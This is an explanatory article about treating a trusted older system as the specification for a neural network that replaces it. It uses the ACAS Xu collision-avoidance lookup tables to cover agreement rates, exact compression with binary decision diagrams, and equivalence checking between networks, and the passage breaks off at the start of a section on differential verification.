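# Using a trusted older system as the specification for the neural network that replaces it

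## What does it mean to use an old system as a specification?

Engineers sometimes train a neural network to replace an older system, which might be a table of stored answers, a set of hand-written rules or an earlier network. They usually do this because the older system is too big or too slow for the machine that has to run it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Nobody writes down what the finished network should output for each possible input, so it can be hard to tell whether an output is a mistake. An older system makes this much easier, because engineers can run both on the same input and check whether the outputs match.

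A *specification* states what a system must do, precisely enough that someone can check the system's behaviour against it. When the outputs of a trusted older system serve as the specification, the older system is the *reference system*, and the neural network trained to take over from it is the *replacement*.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives two natural specifications for ordinary programs, that a program should eventually stop and that two processes should not wait for each other forever. It adds that for a neural network, it may be unclear what correctness means. People train a neural network when they have many examples of a task but no definition of it. Anyone who could define, in terms of pixel values, which photographs show a pedestrian could program that definition instead of training a network. *AutoSpec* (2024) says that current methods of formal verification,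 which is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, are limited by their need for hand-written specifications. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) call the general problem of specifying a network at most partly solved, but they consider it comparatively easy to specify that a new network must behave like an old one.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance table

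ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a clear example. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is intended to replace the equipment that all large commercial aircraft must carry today, and it was successfully flight-tested on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014.

The system takes seven inputs. Six describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance, its angle from the nose of one's own aircraft, its heading relative to one's own, the speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they lose vertical separation. The seventh is the previous advisory, which helps keep successive advisories consistent. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3.0 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

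The designers treated an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads from one state to the next with known probabilities and each step has a cost. A collision costs a great deal and an unnecessary alert costs a little. Dynamic programming then computes, for every state $s$ and advisory $a$, the expected total cost $Q(s,a)$ of giving that advisory now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. In textbook form,

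$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ the probability of arriving in state $s'$. All of this work happens on the ground. In the air the system only has to round each measurement to the nearest value on a fixed grid, read off five stored numbers, and give the advisory with the lowest cost. (Some papers store scores instead of costs and pick the highest, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.)

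ACAS Xu also does more with the stored numbers than compare them to pick an action. Because sensors are imperfect, it works with a weighted set of states the aircraft might be in and combines the numbers across that set before choosing an action. It can also combine them across several intruders.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with 120 million grid points and five numbers at each, for a total of 600 million numbers and more than two gigabytes. The designers had already thinned it by a factor of 180 from an original of hundreds of gigabytes. Sizes differ between versions. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each table holds nearly 90 million states in 944 megabytes.

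Two gigabytes is a small amount of memory for a phone, but certifying a new aircraft computer takes a lot of time and money. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted something that would run on computers already in service, and estimated that anything under 120 megabytes would do. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the latest variants of one GE flight computer have 512 megabytes of memory, still far less than the four gigabytes or more that the table would need.

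This is why researchers tried a network. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained one on the table's entries and cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. A later version divided the task among 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. None of these networks reproduces the table exactly.

### A reference system compared with a list of properties

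The usual way to specify a network is to list properties that it must have. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair: a condition $\Phi$ on the input and a condition $\Psi$ on the output. The network $N$ satisfies it if, for every input $x$,

$$\Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(N(x)).$$

Nothing follows for an input that fails $\Phi$.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten such properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks and tried to prove them. One requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Two others forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, but permit all four turns, including whichever turn is worst. These requirements are sensible, but six of the ten apply to only one network each, and a network could satisfy the whole list and still give a dangerous advisory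 in any encounter that the list does not mention.

With a reference system $R$ the requirement becomes

$$N(x) \sim R(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X,$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs that matter and $\sim$ is whatever relation people have agreed to count as "the same answer". If $R$ is a lookup table, this amounts to a list of properties after all, only an enormous one, with a separate entry for each grid point. Christensen and colleagues adopt this requirement for simplified versions of the aircraft tables: the output must match the table's advisory at every grid point. They point out that this is stricter than any accuracy target, since a network that is right 99.9% of the time fails it.

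Using an old system as the specification also changes the purpose of training. Machine-learning practitioners normally hold back some data to test how well a network handles inputs it wasn't trained on. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same complete table, because it contains every input on the grid. Their network has to compress a known function, so overfitting, normally a fault, is desirable.

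Requiring exact agreement with a table can penalize a network for choosing an advisory that is almost as good. The table names only one best advisory in each state, and Julian and colleagues found the gap between best and second best to be small in many states. Exact agreement also preserves the table's quirks. Plots of the original table's advisories look jagged because of the grid, and the first network smoothed the edges. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that this network did better than the table on its safety and operational measures in simulations of 1.5 million encounters. A list of the properties people want would allow the smoothing, but exact agreement counts every smoothed edge as an error. A reference system records what one earlier design does, which can differ from what people want.

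Some specifications combine comparison against a reference with rules that don't need one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes networks that take over jobs inside computer systems, such as looking up records in a database or estimating how many records a query will return. The specifications limit the prediction error, which has to be measured against a right answer. For the estimating networks, they also require that a larger input should give a larger output, which needs no reference.

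A specification is harder to write when the reference system is itself a network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the mainstream specification languages deal with one network at a time, so they cannot express a property of several networks together. Someone therefore has to build a combined network or use a tool made for comparing networks. A reference table is easier to handle because each entry can be turned into an ordinary property.

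### From side-by-side testing to distillation

Programmers were comparing systems side by side long before anyone trained a network on a collision-avoidance table. They did so because of the test oracle problem, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. A computer can easily generate millions of test inputs, but working out the right output for each takes much more effort.

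*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a method of testing in which several comparable programs receive the same input. If one gives a different result, a person looks for a bug. McKeeman's team at the computer maker DIGITAL tested compilers for the C programming language this way, using randomly generated programs as inputs. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another failed on a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros. McKeeman saw a special use for the method when a company replaces old software, because the new implementation is then meant to behave identically to the old one.

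He also recognized that two compilers can disagree and both be right, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. When two compilers disagreed, the team reran the test program with extra checks and threw the test out if the program had broken the rules of the language. They also threw out any test that crashed the comparison compiler. Comparing systems this way has since become routine. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, examines its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of a system on the same input.

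In machine learning, the older system instead became a source of training data. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large collections of models into smaller, faster ones for devices such as hearing aids. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana later explained the method, which is to pass unlabelled data through the large model, collect its scores, and train a small network on those scores instead of the original labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised this under the name *distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs.

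Those figures measure errors against the true digit, not disagreements between student and teacher. That was the right choice for Hinton and his co-authors, who wanted an accurate small model. They also reported that when a student cannot match its teacher exactly, it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer. The teacher's outputs serve as useful training examples, but they don't define what counts as correct.

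In the aircraft case, one table supplies the network's training examples and then serves as the standard that the network has to meet. An old system that supplies good training examples may not be a good standard, and three conditions determine whether it is.

### Three conditions

**The old system must produce an output for every input that matters.** McKeeman discarded tests that crashed the comparison compiler because they left no output to compare with. Gaps can also be less obvious. The simplified horizontal table that Christensen and colleagues use fixes both aircraft speeds at 200 feet per second, so it has no entry for a faster intruder. Even inside the table's range, real measurements almost never fall exactly on a grid point, and checking every grid point doesn't verify the network's outputs between them. The old system's rounding rule gives an output for those measurements, but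 engineers have to decide whether that rule is part of the specification or just a convenience of the old design.

**The old system's answers must be the ones people want.** The ACAS Xu advisories are best only under the designers' model of how aircraft move and the penalties they chose. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from *Reluplex* against the five tables, and four failed on at least one table. The tables may still be right and the properties too broad, since Katz and his co-authors had stated some of the properties for a single network and had already judged violations of another property to be acceptable. Somebody has to decide whether the table or the property prevails, because comparing the network with the table cannot settle that.

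**The specification must define what counts as "the same answer."** For ACAS Xu, it could mean the same advisory or nearly the same costs. Boniol and colleagues compressed each table to under three megabytes without a neural network and without changing a single advisory. Their version meets the first definition, but it drops the costs, so it cannot handle encounters with several intruders, where the system needs the costs to weigh one threat against another.

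A definition can also be impossible to meet. A network's outputs vary continuously with the measured distance, while the table's costs jump wherever rounding switches from one grid value to the next. If a cost jumps by 10 at such a boundary, any continuous function must be off by at least 5 right beside it, no matter how long the network is trained. No such network could therefore match the table's costs to within 1 for every possible measurement, though one might do so at the grid points alone.

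Other kinds of old system run into trouble in other places.

| Old system | Does it answer on the inputs that matter? | Are its answers the wanted ones? | What counts as the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lookup table, such as ACAS Xu | At every grid point; elsewhere only through a rounding rule | As far as the designers' model and costs are right | The same advisory, or costs within a margin |
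| Rule base, such as a bank's rules for flagging payments | Only where a rule applies, and rules can conflict | As far as the authors of the rules foresaw the case | The same decision |
| Older neural network | Always gives an output, even on inputs unlike its training data | As far as earlier testing supports | The same top class, or outputs within a margin |
| Weaker language model | Gives some reply to almost any prompt | Often not, on hard tasks | Clear for a choice between fixed labels; unsettled for free text |

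Of the older systems, a weaker language model is the least suited to serve as a specification. Developers build a stronger model largely because the weaker one gets hard questions wrong, so building a replacement that agreed with it on every question would be a waste of effort.

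## How closely do neural networks reproduce the aircraft collision-avoidance table?

Because the table is finite, researchers can run a network at every grid point and count how often its advisory matches the table's. The share of inputs on which two systems give the same top answer is their *agreement rate*. Most published rates for ACAS Xu and its simplified versions lie between 95% and 98%. Agreement is much lower in states where the table advises a turn, but the averages mostly reflect the more common states where it advises "clear of conflict".

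### Training a network to keep the table's choices

Julian and colleagues built the first network in 2016. It takes the seven inputs that describe an encounter and estimates the cost of each of the five advisories. It has about 600,000 parameters, and training took four days on four graphics processors. The network estimates all five costs because ACAS Xu needs them, although predicting only the best advisory would have been simpler.

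Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The usual loss for predicting numbers is the squared error, which works badly here because the two best advisories often have nearly equal costs. Suppose the table's costs are 10 for a weak left turn and 11 for a strong left turn. A network that predicts 9.2 and 11.8 keeps the right order, and one that predicts 10.8 and 10.2 reverses it. Both networks are off by 0.8 on each advisory, giving the same total squared error of 1.28, so training does not favor the first.

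Julian and his co-authors therefore penalized an error more heavily if it pushed towards the wrong choice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version as a formula. If $e$ is the predicted cost minus the table's cost, the loss for each advisory is

$$\ell(e)=\begin{cases} 4c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{for the table's best advisory, if } e>0\\ c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{for any other advisory, if } e<0\\ e^2 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

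with $c=40$. The factor of 4 makes up for there being four other advisories for each best one. In the example, the network with the right order still has a loss of 1.28, but the loss of the other rises to 288.

The 2016 network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turn advisories when trained with ordinary squared error, and 90–94% when trained with the asymmetric loss. With the asymmetric loss, its best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of all states.

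The network reproduced the costs themselves less faithfully. In about 24% of states, it differed from the table on the two best advisories or their order. Designers tune ACAS Xu by adding small extra costs during flight, for example to stop it from ending a strong turn too early. The asymmetric loss made this tuning less effective because it tends to widen the gap between the best advisory and the next. In their 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues found that the extra costs changed the table's advisories much more than the network's. They fixed this by adding the extra costs before working out which advisory the loss should protect.

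Speed was another problem, since the single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. ACAS Xu has one second to choose an advisory, may face up to 30 intruders, and considers several possible states for each, so it could need hundreds of network evaluations in that second. Julian and his co-authors split the table by previous advisory (five values) and by time until loss of vertical separation, written $\tau$ (nine values), and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Only one network runs for any given state. The 45 networks were slightly faster than the table and together still took up less than 3 megabytes.

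The designers also had to remove one feature from the training data, a penalty that the table adds to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are still on course to pass close together. The penalty starts abruptly. When trained with it, the network reproduced the jump poorly and lost accuracy elsewhere. The designers used a few lines of ordinary code to add the penalty back to the network's output.

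Later networks match their tables about as often on average. Julian and Kochenderfer made two simplified public systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. Their networks match those systems' tables 97.9% and 94.9% of the time, respectively. The best designs by Christensen and colleagues reached at least 97% on versions of the same two systems. They found that small networks did much better when trained to give only the best advisory instead of all five costs. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) reports the opposite result on ACAS Xu itself, where networks that predicted costs were more accurate, so it isn't clear that dropping the costs always helps.

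### The 2026 audit

Boniol and colleagues tested five networks, one for each previous advisory, from the 45 that Katz and his co-authors had studied. They compared each network's advisories with those of the corresponding table, point by point, and counted the "clear of conflict" states separately from the states where the table advises a turn.

| Network | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
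|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

Boniol and his co-authors attribute the gap to the turn regions, which are hard to approximate because they are narrow and have complicated borders. That probably explains part of the gap, but the networks also had not been trained on the tables used in the audit.

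Katz and colleagues published their work on the networks in 2017 and called them an early prototype. Julian, who helped build them, wrote with Kochenderfer that they were trained on an early version of the table. Boniol and colleagues describe their tables as certified and cite the ED-275 standard of December 2020. According to RTCA (2021), the American standards body, a committee had approval of that standard on its agenda for 9 September 2020, three years after the networks appeared.

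The grids differ too. The early table has 120 million points, while the five tables in the audit have about 449 million. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) lists nine values of $\tau$ for the networks, while the audited tables have ten. Some of the disagreements must therefore come from changes to the table between versions, but the audit can't show how many.

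The choice of test states might also have lowered the scores. Each network was trained for a single value of $\tau$. Boniol and his co-authors tested the first network for each table, which is the one for $\tau=0$ in Bak and Tran's numbering, but they don't say whether they used only states with that value. If they also used other values, they tested these networks on states meant for other networks in the set.

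Changes to the table can't explain all of the mismatch, though. Katz and his co-authors found an input on which one of the networks contradicted the table it was trained on, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The 2016 network also failed to reproduce 6–10% of the turn advisories in its own table, but it was a single large network, so its error rate is only a rough guide to those of the 45 small ones. Testing the five networks against the early table would separate the effect of changes to the table from the networks' own errors. Until someone does that, the 57–70% figure describes how well old networks match a newer table, not how accurate this kind of training can be.

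### How an average hides the turns

The audit is more useful as a warning about averages. If $p_a$ is the share of states in which the table gives advisory $a$, and $A_a$ is the agreement rate within those states, then the overall agreement rate is

$$A=\sum_a p_a A_a .$$

A rare advisory has a small $p_a$, so it barely affects the total. Suppose the table gives "clear of conflict" in 95% of states. This is plausible for distant intruders. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* gives a share of 95% for distances above 10,000 feet, but only 15% below 5,000 feet.

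With the first network's results, the overall agreement rate would be

$$0.95\times 97.76\% + 0.05\times 57.44\% \approx 95.7\%.$$

Out of a million states, 950,000 would be "clear of conflict" and 50,000 would call for a turn. The network would disagree with the table on 21,280 states in each group, so half of all the disagreements would fall in the 5% of states where the aircraft has to turn.

A program that always answers "clear of conflict", and so never avoids another aircraft, would score 95% on the same test. The third network would score only 91.1%, although it matches more than two-thirds of the turns, so choosing by average score would favor the program over the network.

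Reporting the agreement rate for each advisory separately avoids this. A *confusion matrix*, with a row for each advisory from the table and a column for each advisory from the network, also shows which advisory the network gave instead. The audit puts all four turns in one group. When the table advises a strong left turn, the audit's figures therefore don't distinguish a weak left turn from the network, which may do little harm, from "clear of conflict" or a right turn.

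Disagreements can also be weighted by their cost, using numbers that are already in the table. If $Q(x,a)$ is the table's cost for advisory $a$ in state $x$, and $N(x)$ is the network's advisory, the extra cost of following the network is

$$Q(x,N(x))-\min_a Q(x,a).$$

The added cost is zero when the network picks the table's best advisory. Suppose the table's costs in some state are 10 for a weak left turn, 10.2 for a strong left turn and 60 for "clear of conflict". A network that picks the strong turn adds 0.2, and one that picks "clear of conflict" adds 50, but each counts as one error in the agreement rate.

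Weighting disagreements by cost could make the audit's results look better or worse. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* notes that the advisories' costs are very close together when the intruder is extremely near, which means many disagreements there might add little cost. A few high-cost disagreements could matter more than all of those together, and an average of the extra cost could hide them, so it makes sense to report the largest value as well. Any mistakes in the costs that the designers chose would also affect the measure.

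These figures don't measure the share of flying time in which a network departs from the table. The designers of the early table spaced its grid points farther apart where the stored values vary smoothly, so the points don't represent equal amounts of flying time. To estimate how often a disagreement would occur in service, engineers have to weight each state by how often aircraft encounter it. Even then, agreement on single advisories doesn't show whether a whole encounter ends safely.

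### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and his co-authors compressed the tables exactly with *binary decision diagrams*. They first numbered the grid values of each input in binary. For one of the five tables, a state then takes 30 bits: four each for $\tau$ and the two speeds, and six each for the distance and the two angles.

A decision tree could test these bits one after another and end in an advisory, but a full tree would have about a billion endpoints. A binary decision diagram shrinks the tree by merging identical subtrees into one shared copy and leaving out any test whose outcome doesn't affect the result.

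The aircraft table suits this method because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. For one distance and one value of $\tau$, the table has 219,024 combinations of angles and speeds. If the advisory is "clear of conflict" in all of them, a diagram that tests distance and $\tau$ first needs no further tests, so a single path can replace all those entries.

The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the tests. For the table with "strong right" as the previous advisory, the first ordering gave a diagram with 902,180 nodes, or decision points. Software that searches for better orderings cut that to 483,638. It put the bits for $\tau$ near the end, which Boniol and his co-authors take as a sign that $\tau$ has limited influence on the advisory. They suggest that splitting the networks by $\tau$, as Julian and his co-authors did, may not have been the best choice. Boniol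 and his co-authors also kept the diagram smaller by numbering the grid values with a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by a single bit, so neighbouring states are more likely to share parts of the diagram.

Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. The researchers turned the diagrams into ordinary C code, ran it on every entry in the tables, and found no differences. On four small embedded computers, the code took an average of 3–7 microseconds to find an advisory, compared with 72–514 for the networks.

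Much of the reduction comes from discarding the costs. A table has nearly 90 million states, and three bits are enough to record which of five advisories is best, so a plain list of advisories would take about 34 megabytes. Dropping the costs makes a table about 28 times smaller, and using a diagram instead of a list shrinks it by another factor of 12 to 19. The five diagrams take about 12 megabytes in total, whereas five plain lists would take 168, more than the 120 that Julian and his co-authors were aiming for.

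The missing costs matter as soon as a second intruder appears. ACAS Xu looks up the costs for each intruder separately and then combines them, either by adding them or by taking the worst for each advisory. Here is a case with invented costs and only three of the advisories:

| Advisory | Cost for intruder A | Cost for intruder B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Weak right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
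| Clear of conflict | 20 | 1 | 21 |

The best advisory is a left turn for A alone, "clear of conflict" for B alone, and a right turn for both together. Nobody could work out the right turn from the two separate advisories. The same difficulty arises with one intruder if its position is uncertain. Boniol and his co-authors estimate that adding costs to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits and make them substantially larger, and they leave this as an open problem.

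### When is a network needed at all?

ACAS Xu doesn't need a neural network if there is one intruder and the system works from a single measured state. The diagrams fit the available memory, run quickly and give the table's advisory at every grid point. The networks are smaller, at about half a megabyte per table, but saving another ten megabytes is a poor reason to accept errors. A network trained to give only the best advisory is especially hard to justify, because it also loses the costs. Christensen and his co-authors would correct such a network with a stored list of its errors, which restores the right advisories but not the costs.

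The case for a network is stronger when the system needs the costs. In 2016, Julian and his co-authors also tried origami compression, which keeps the costs and merges parts of the table that are nearly identical. Its most accurate version changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states but took 813 megabytes. The smallest version took 173 megabytes and changed the best advisory in 11.6% of states. They later tried decision trees that store average costs, and found that trees of up to 100 megabytes changed more than 6%. The network changed about 2% and needed 2.4 megabytes. So for several intruders, a network was the only one of these options that met the memory limit and changed few advisories, though its costs were approximate and often put the advisories in a different order from the table.

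A network also handles measurements between grid points without rounding them, but this is an advantage only if the specification omits the table's rounding rule.

Exact compression also needs a table to start from, and most neural network tasks don't have one. A state in the aircraft table takes 30 bits. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, takes 6,272 bits, so nobody could list every possible image or store an answer for each. The reference system for such a task has to be a program or another network, and testing the replacement on every input is impossible.

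## How can agreement between the old and new systems be proved?

A proof of agreement covers every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tried. *Equivalence checking* means searching for either such a proof or an input on which the two systems disagree. The method depends on the reference system. Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but if the reference system is another network, they usually have to reason about whole ranges of inputs at once. In both cases, they must first define agreement exactly.

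### Three definitions of agreement

Suppose a reference network $f$ and a replacement $g$ each turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers, one for each possible answer. The two networks are *epsilon-equivalent* on a region $X$ if those numbers never differ by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

$$|f_i(x)-g_i(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X \text{ and every answer } i.$$

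The old and new systems are *top-1 equivalent* if they give the same highest-ranked answer for every $x$ in $X$. For ACAS Xu, the highest-ranked answer is the advisory with the lowest cost.

Two networks can meet either definition without meeting the other. If $f$ outputs (0.51, 0.49) and $g$ outputs (0.49, 0.51), the numbers differ by only 0.02, but the top answer changes. If $f$ outputs (0.9, 0.1) and $g$ outputs (0.6, 0.4), the top answer is the same, but the numbers differ by 0.3. Epsilon-equivalence suits a system that uses the numbers, as ACAS Xu does when it combines costs for several intruders, while top-1 equivalence suits a system that acts only on the top answer.

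The choice also matters when engineers replace a system several times. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* that if one network is approximately equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, the first and third may not be approximately equivalent. If each of ten successive versions stays within 0.05 of the one before, the last could be 0.5 away from the original. Top-1 equivalence does carry over from the original to the last version. Engineers who rely on epsilon-equivalence should therefore compare each new version with the original reference system, or add up the allowed errors.

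Top-1 equivalence is very strict on a large region. Somewhere in the region, the reference network's two best answers are almost tied, and a tiny change in the network can reverse them. Teuber and colleagues therefore define *delta-top-1 equivalence*, which requires the same top answer only where the reference network's confidence is at least $\delta$, a threshold of one half or more. Many classifiers calculate confidence from their raw scores $z$ with the softmax function,

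$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A high confidence guarantees a minimum lead in the raw scores. If $p_i\ge\delta$, then moving the terms for answer $i$ to one side gives

$$(1-\delta)\,e^{z_i}\;\ge\;\delta\sum_{j\ne i}e^{z_j}\;\ge\;\delta\,e^{z_j}$$

for any single rival $j$, and taking logarithms gives

$$z_i-z_j\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For $\delta=0.9$, this margin is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The top answer stays the same if every raw score moves by less than half the margin. In the worst case, the leading score falls and a rival score rises by just under 1.1 each, and the leader is still ahead. So a proof that each raw score differs by at most 1 between the two networks also proves that the replacement keeps every answer the reference network gives with at least 90% confidence.

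The same argument works for a table of costs, without softmax. If the best advisory's cost is at least 2 lower than every other advisory's, any network that estimates each cost to within less than 1 will choose it. This helps less in the many aircraft states where the two lowest costs are nearly equal.

Delta-top-1 equivalence depends on the reference network's confidence being meaningful. If the reference network never reaches 90% confidence in a region, the requirement for $\delta=0.9$ holds there automatically, even if the replacement gives a different answer every time. Anyone reporting such a proof should also report how much of the region has reference confidence high enough for the requirement to apply.

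### When the reference system is a table

The simplest way to compare a network with a table is to make sure that the network only receives inputs that are in the table. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each measurement to the nearest grid value before it reaches the network. A computer can then run the network on every input it could receive.

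They tried this on their own collision-avoidance networks because the developers of ACAS Xu couldn't share the original training data for regulatory reasons. They extended the public HorizontalCAS system to make a table, and trained networks on the part of it for one previous advisory and one value of $\tau$. That part has 32 distances, 41 values for each of two angles and four values for each of two speeds, or 860,672 grid points in total. Running a network with five layers of 50 neurons on all of them took 0.38 seconds, and running one with seven layers of 100 took 0.87 seconds.

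The larger network gave the table's advisory at 98.54% of the grid points, so it disagreed at about 12,600. Running the network at every grid point identifies all of those disagreements. At the same speeds, checking one of the 90-million-state tables that Boniol and colleagues used would take between 40 and 90 seconds. Proving agreement with a table therefore takes no more work than measuring the agreement rate exactly.

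The rounding step also makes the network's outputs jump where the table's costs do, which an ordinary network can't do. The network can no longer smooth out those jumps, but Jia and Rinard consider that acceptable because Julian and colleagues had found in simulation that looking up the nearest grid point gives effective advisories. Rounding made the network about 2% slower.

Direct testing also avoids a weakness of most verification software. Computers round the result of almost every calculation with decimals, but verification tools often treat the arithmetic as exact. A tool can therefore prove something about a network that isn't quite true of the program on the aircraft. Jia and Rinard instead run the program itself, on the aircraft's computer or an accurate simulation of it.

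The number of grid points limits the method. Two more inputs with 40 values each would turn 860,672 points into about 1.4 billion.

If engineers want the network to receive unrounded measurements, they also have to check the space between grid points. They can divide it into cells, each containing all the measurements that round to one grid point. The requirement for each cell is an ordinary property of a single network, which must give that grid point's advisory for every measurement in the cell. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* uses cell-by-cell checks on networks for ACAS Xu.

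To check one cell, a verification tool computes the range of outputs the network could produce from all the inputs in that cell. If the right advisory has the lowest cost throughout, the cell passes. If its range of costs overlaps with another advisory's, the tool can split the cell into smaller pieces and try again. At one second per cell, checking 860,672 cells would take about ten days on one processor, though the work is easy to divide among several.

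Cells where the table's advisory changes need a looser rule. Suppose the table gives "weak left" at one grid point and "clear of conflict" at the next. To match both cells, the network would have to switch advisories exactly on the border between them, which training will almost never achieve. A more realistic requirement is for the network to give one of the advisories listed at the surrounding grid points. This permits small shifts in the border but still rules out a right turn where every nearby entry is a left turn.

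### When the reference system is another network

Most research on equivalence checking compares two networks, usually an original and a smaller version of it. The networks are mostly made of *ReLU* neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum $z$ if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues wrote both networks as a set of equations and logical conditions on one shared input. A ReLU neuron with sum $z$ and output $h$ becomes

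$$(z\ge0 \text{ and } h=z)\quad\text{or}\quad(z<0 \text{ and } h=0).$$

They then added the condition that the two outputs disagree and gave everything to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. Any values the solver finds include an input on which the networks disagree. If it shows that no such values exist, the networks are equivalent.

The solver was much better at finding disagreements than at ruling them out. For two differently built networks that recognize handwritten digits, it took two minutes to find an input with different top answers, even though the problem had more than 700,000 variables. To test whether it could prove agreement, Eleftheriadis and colleagues changed one of the 7,960 weights in a digit network and compared the result with the original. The solver proved in 30 seconds that the two networks' outputs never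 differed by more than a generous limit, but it couldn't determine in ten minutes whether their top answers always matched (top-1 equivalence). After a second weight was changed, it proved nothing within ten minutes.

A solver isn't always the right tool, even when it can complete the proof. In one case, a solver took three minutes to prove top-1 equivalence for two small networks trained to spot three consecutive ones in a string of ten bits. There are only 1,024 ten-bit strings, so if no other inputs matter, running both networks on all of them would be far quicker.

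Another method, from *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021), uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons are active. The method divides the input region along the borders where the reference network's neurons switch on or off, then divides each piece further where the replacement's neurons switch. Both networks are linear within each final piece, so standard methods can find the largest difference between them exactly. The two networks can have different numbers of layers and neurons.

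The number of pieces can grow exponentially. An exact version of the program took 54,390 seconds on nine test problems. Teuber and colleagues cut this to 2,489 seconds by first approximating the neurons' behaviour and dividing a region only when the approximation was too loose to give an answer. The method works worst on near-copies. If the replacement's weights are slightly rounded versions of the original's, matching neurons switch for almost the same inputs, which creates many very thin pieces and causes numerical errors.

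Checks like these can also guide training. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) join the original and compressed networks into one, with a final layer that subtracts one network's outputs from the other's. The largest possible output of the joint network is the largest gap between the two. If the gap is too big, they use its size to set new training targets for the compressed network, retrain it and measure again. They stop when the gap is small enough or time runs out, so success isn't guaranteed.

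### Why proof is hard in the worst case

The difference between finding a disagreement and ruling one out isn't limited to one solver. Anyone can check whether two networks disagree on a particular input by running both, but there may be no comparably short way to confirm that they never disagree.

Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding an input that breaks epsilon-equivalence is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. This means that a solution is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as for any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Proving that no such input exists is *coNP-complete*, the matching term for showing that a search of this kind has no solution. In later work, Teuber and colleagues showed that proving top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete and that proving delta-top-1 equivalence is at least as hard.

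In the worst case, the running time of every known method for such problems grows exponentially. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so a pair has 600. If each neuron can be on or off, there are $2^{600}$ combinations, far too many to check one by one. In practice, most combinations never occur, and many neurons stay on or off throughout a small region of inputs. Some pairs are much easier than others, including pairs with nearly the same weights, provided the method uses the similarity.

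### Tracking the difference between two networks

*Differential verification* proves agreement between two networks by tracking the difference between them from layer to layer, as well as the range of values in each network. Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced it in 2020 with two programs, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff.

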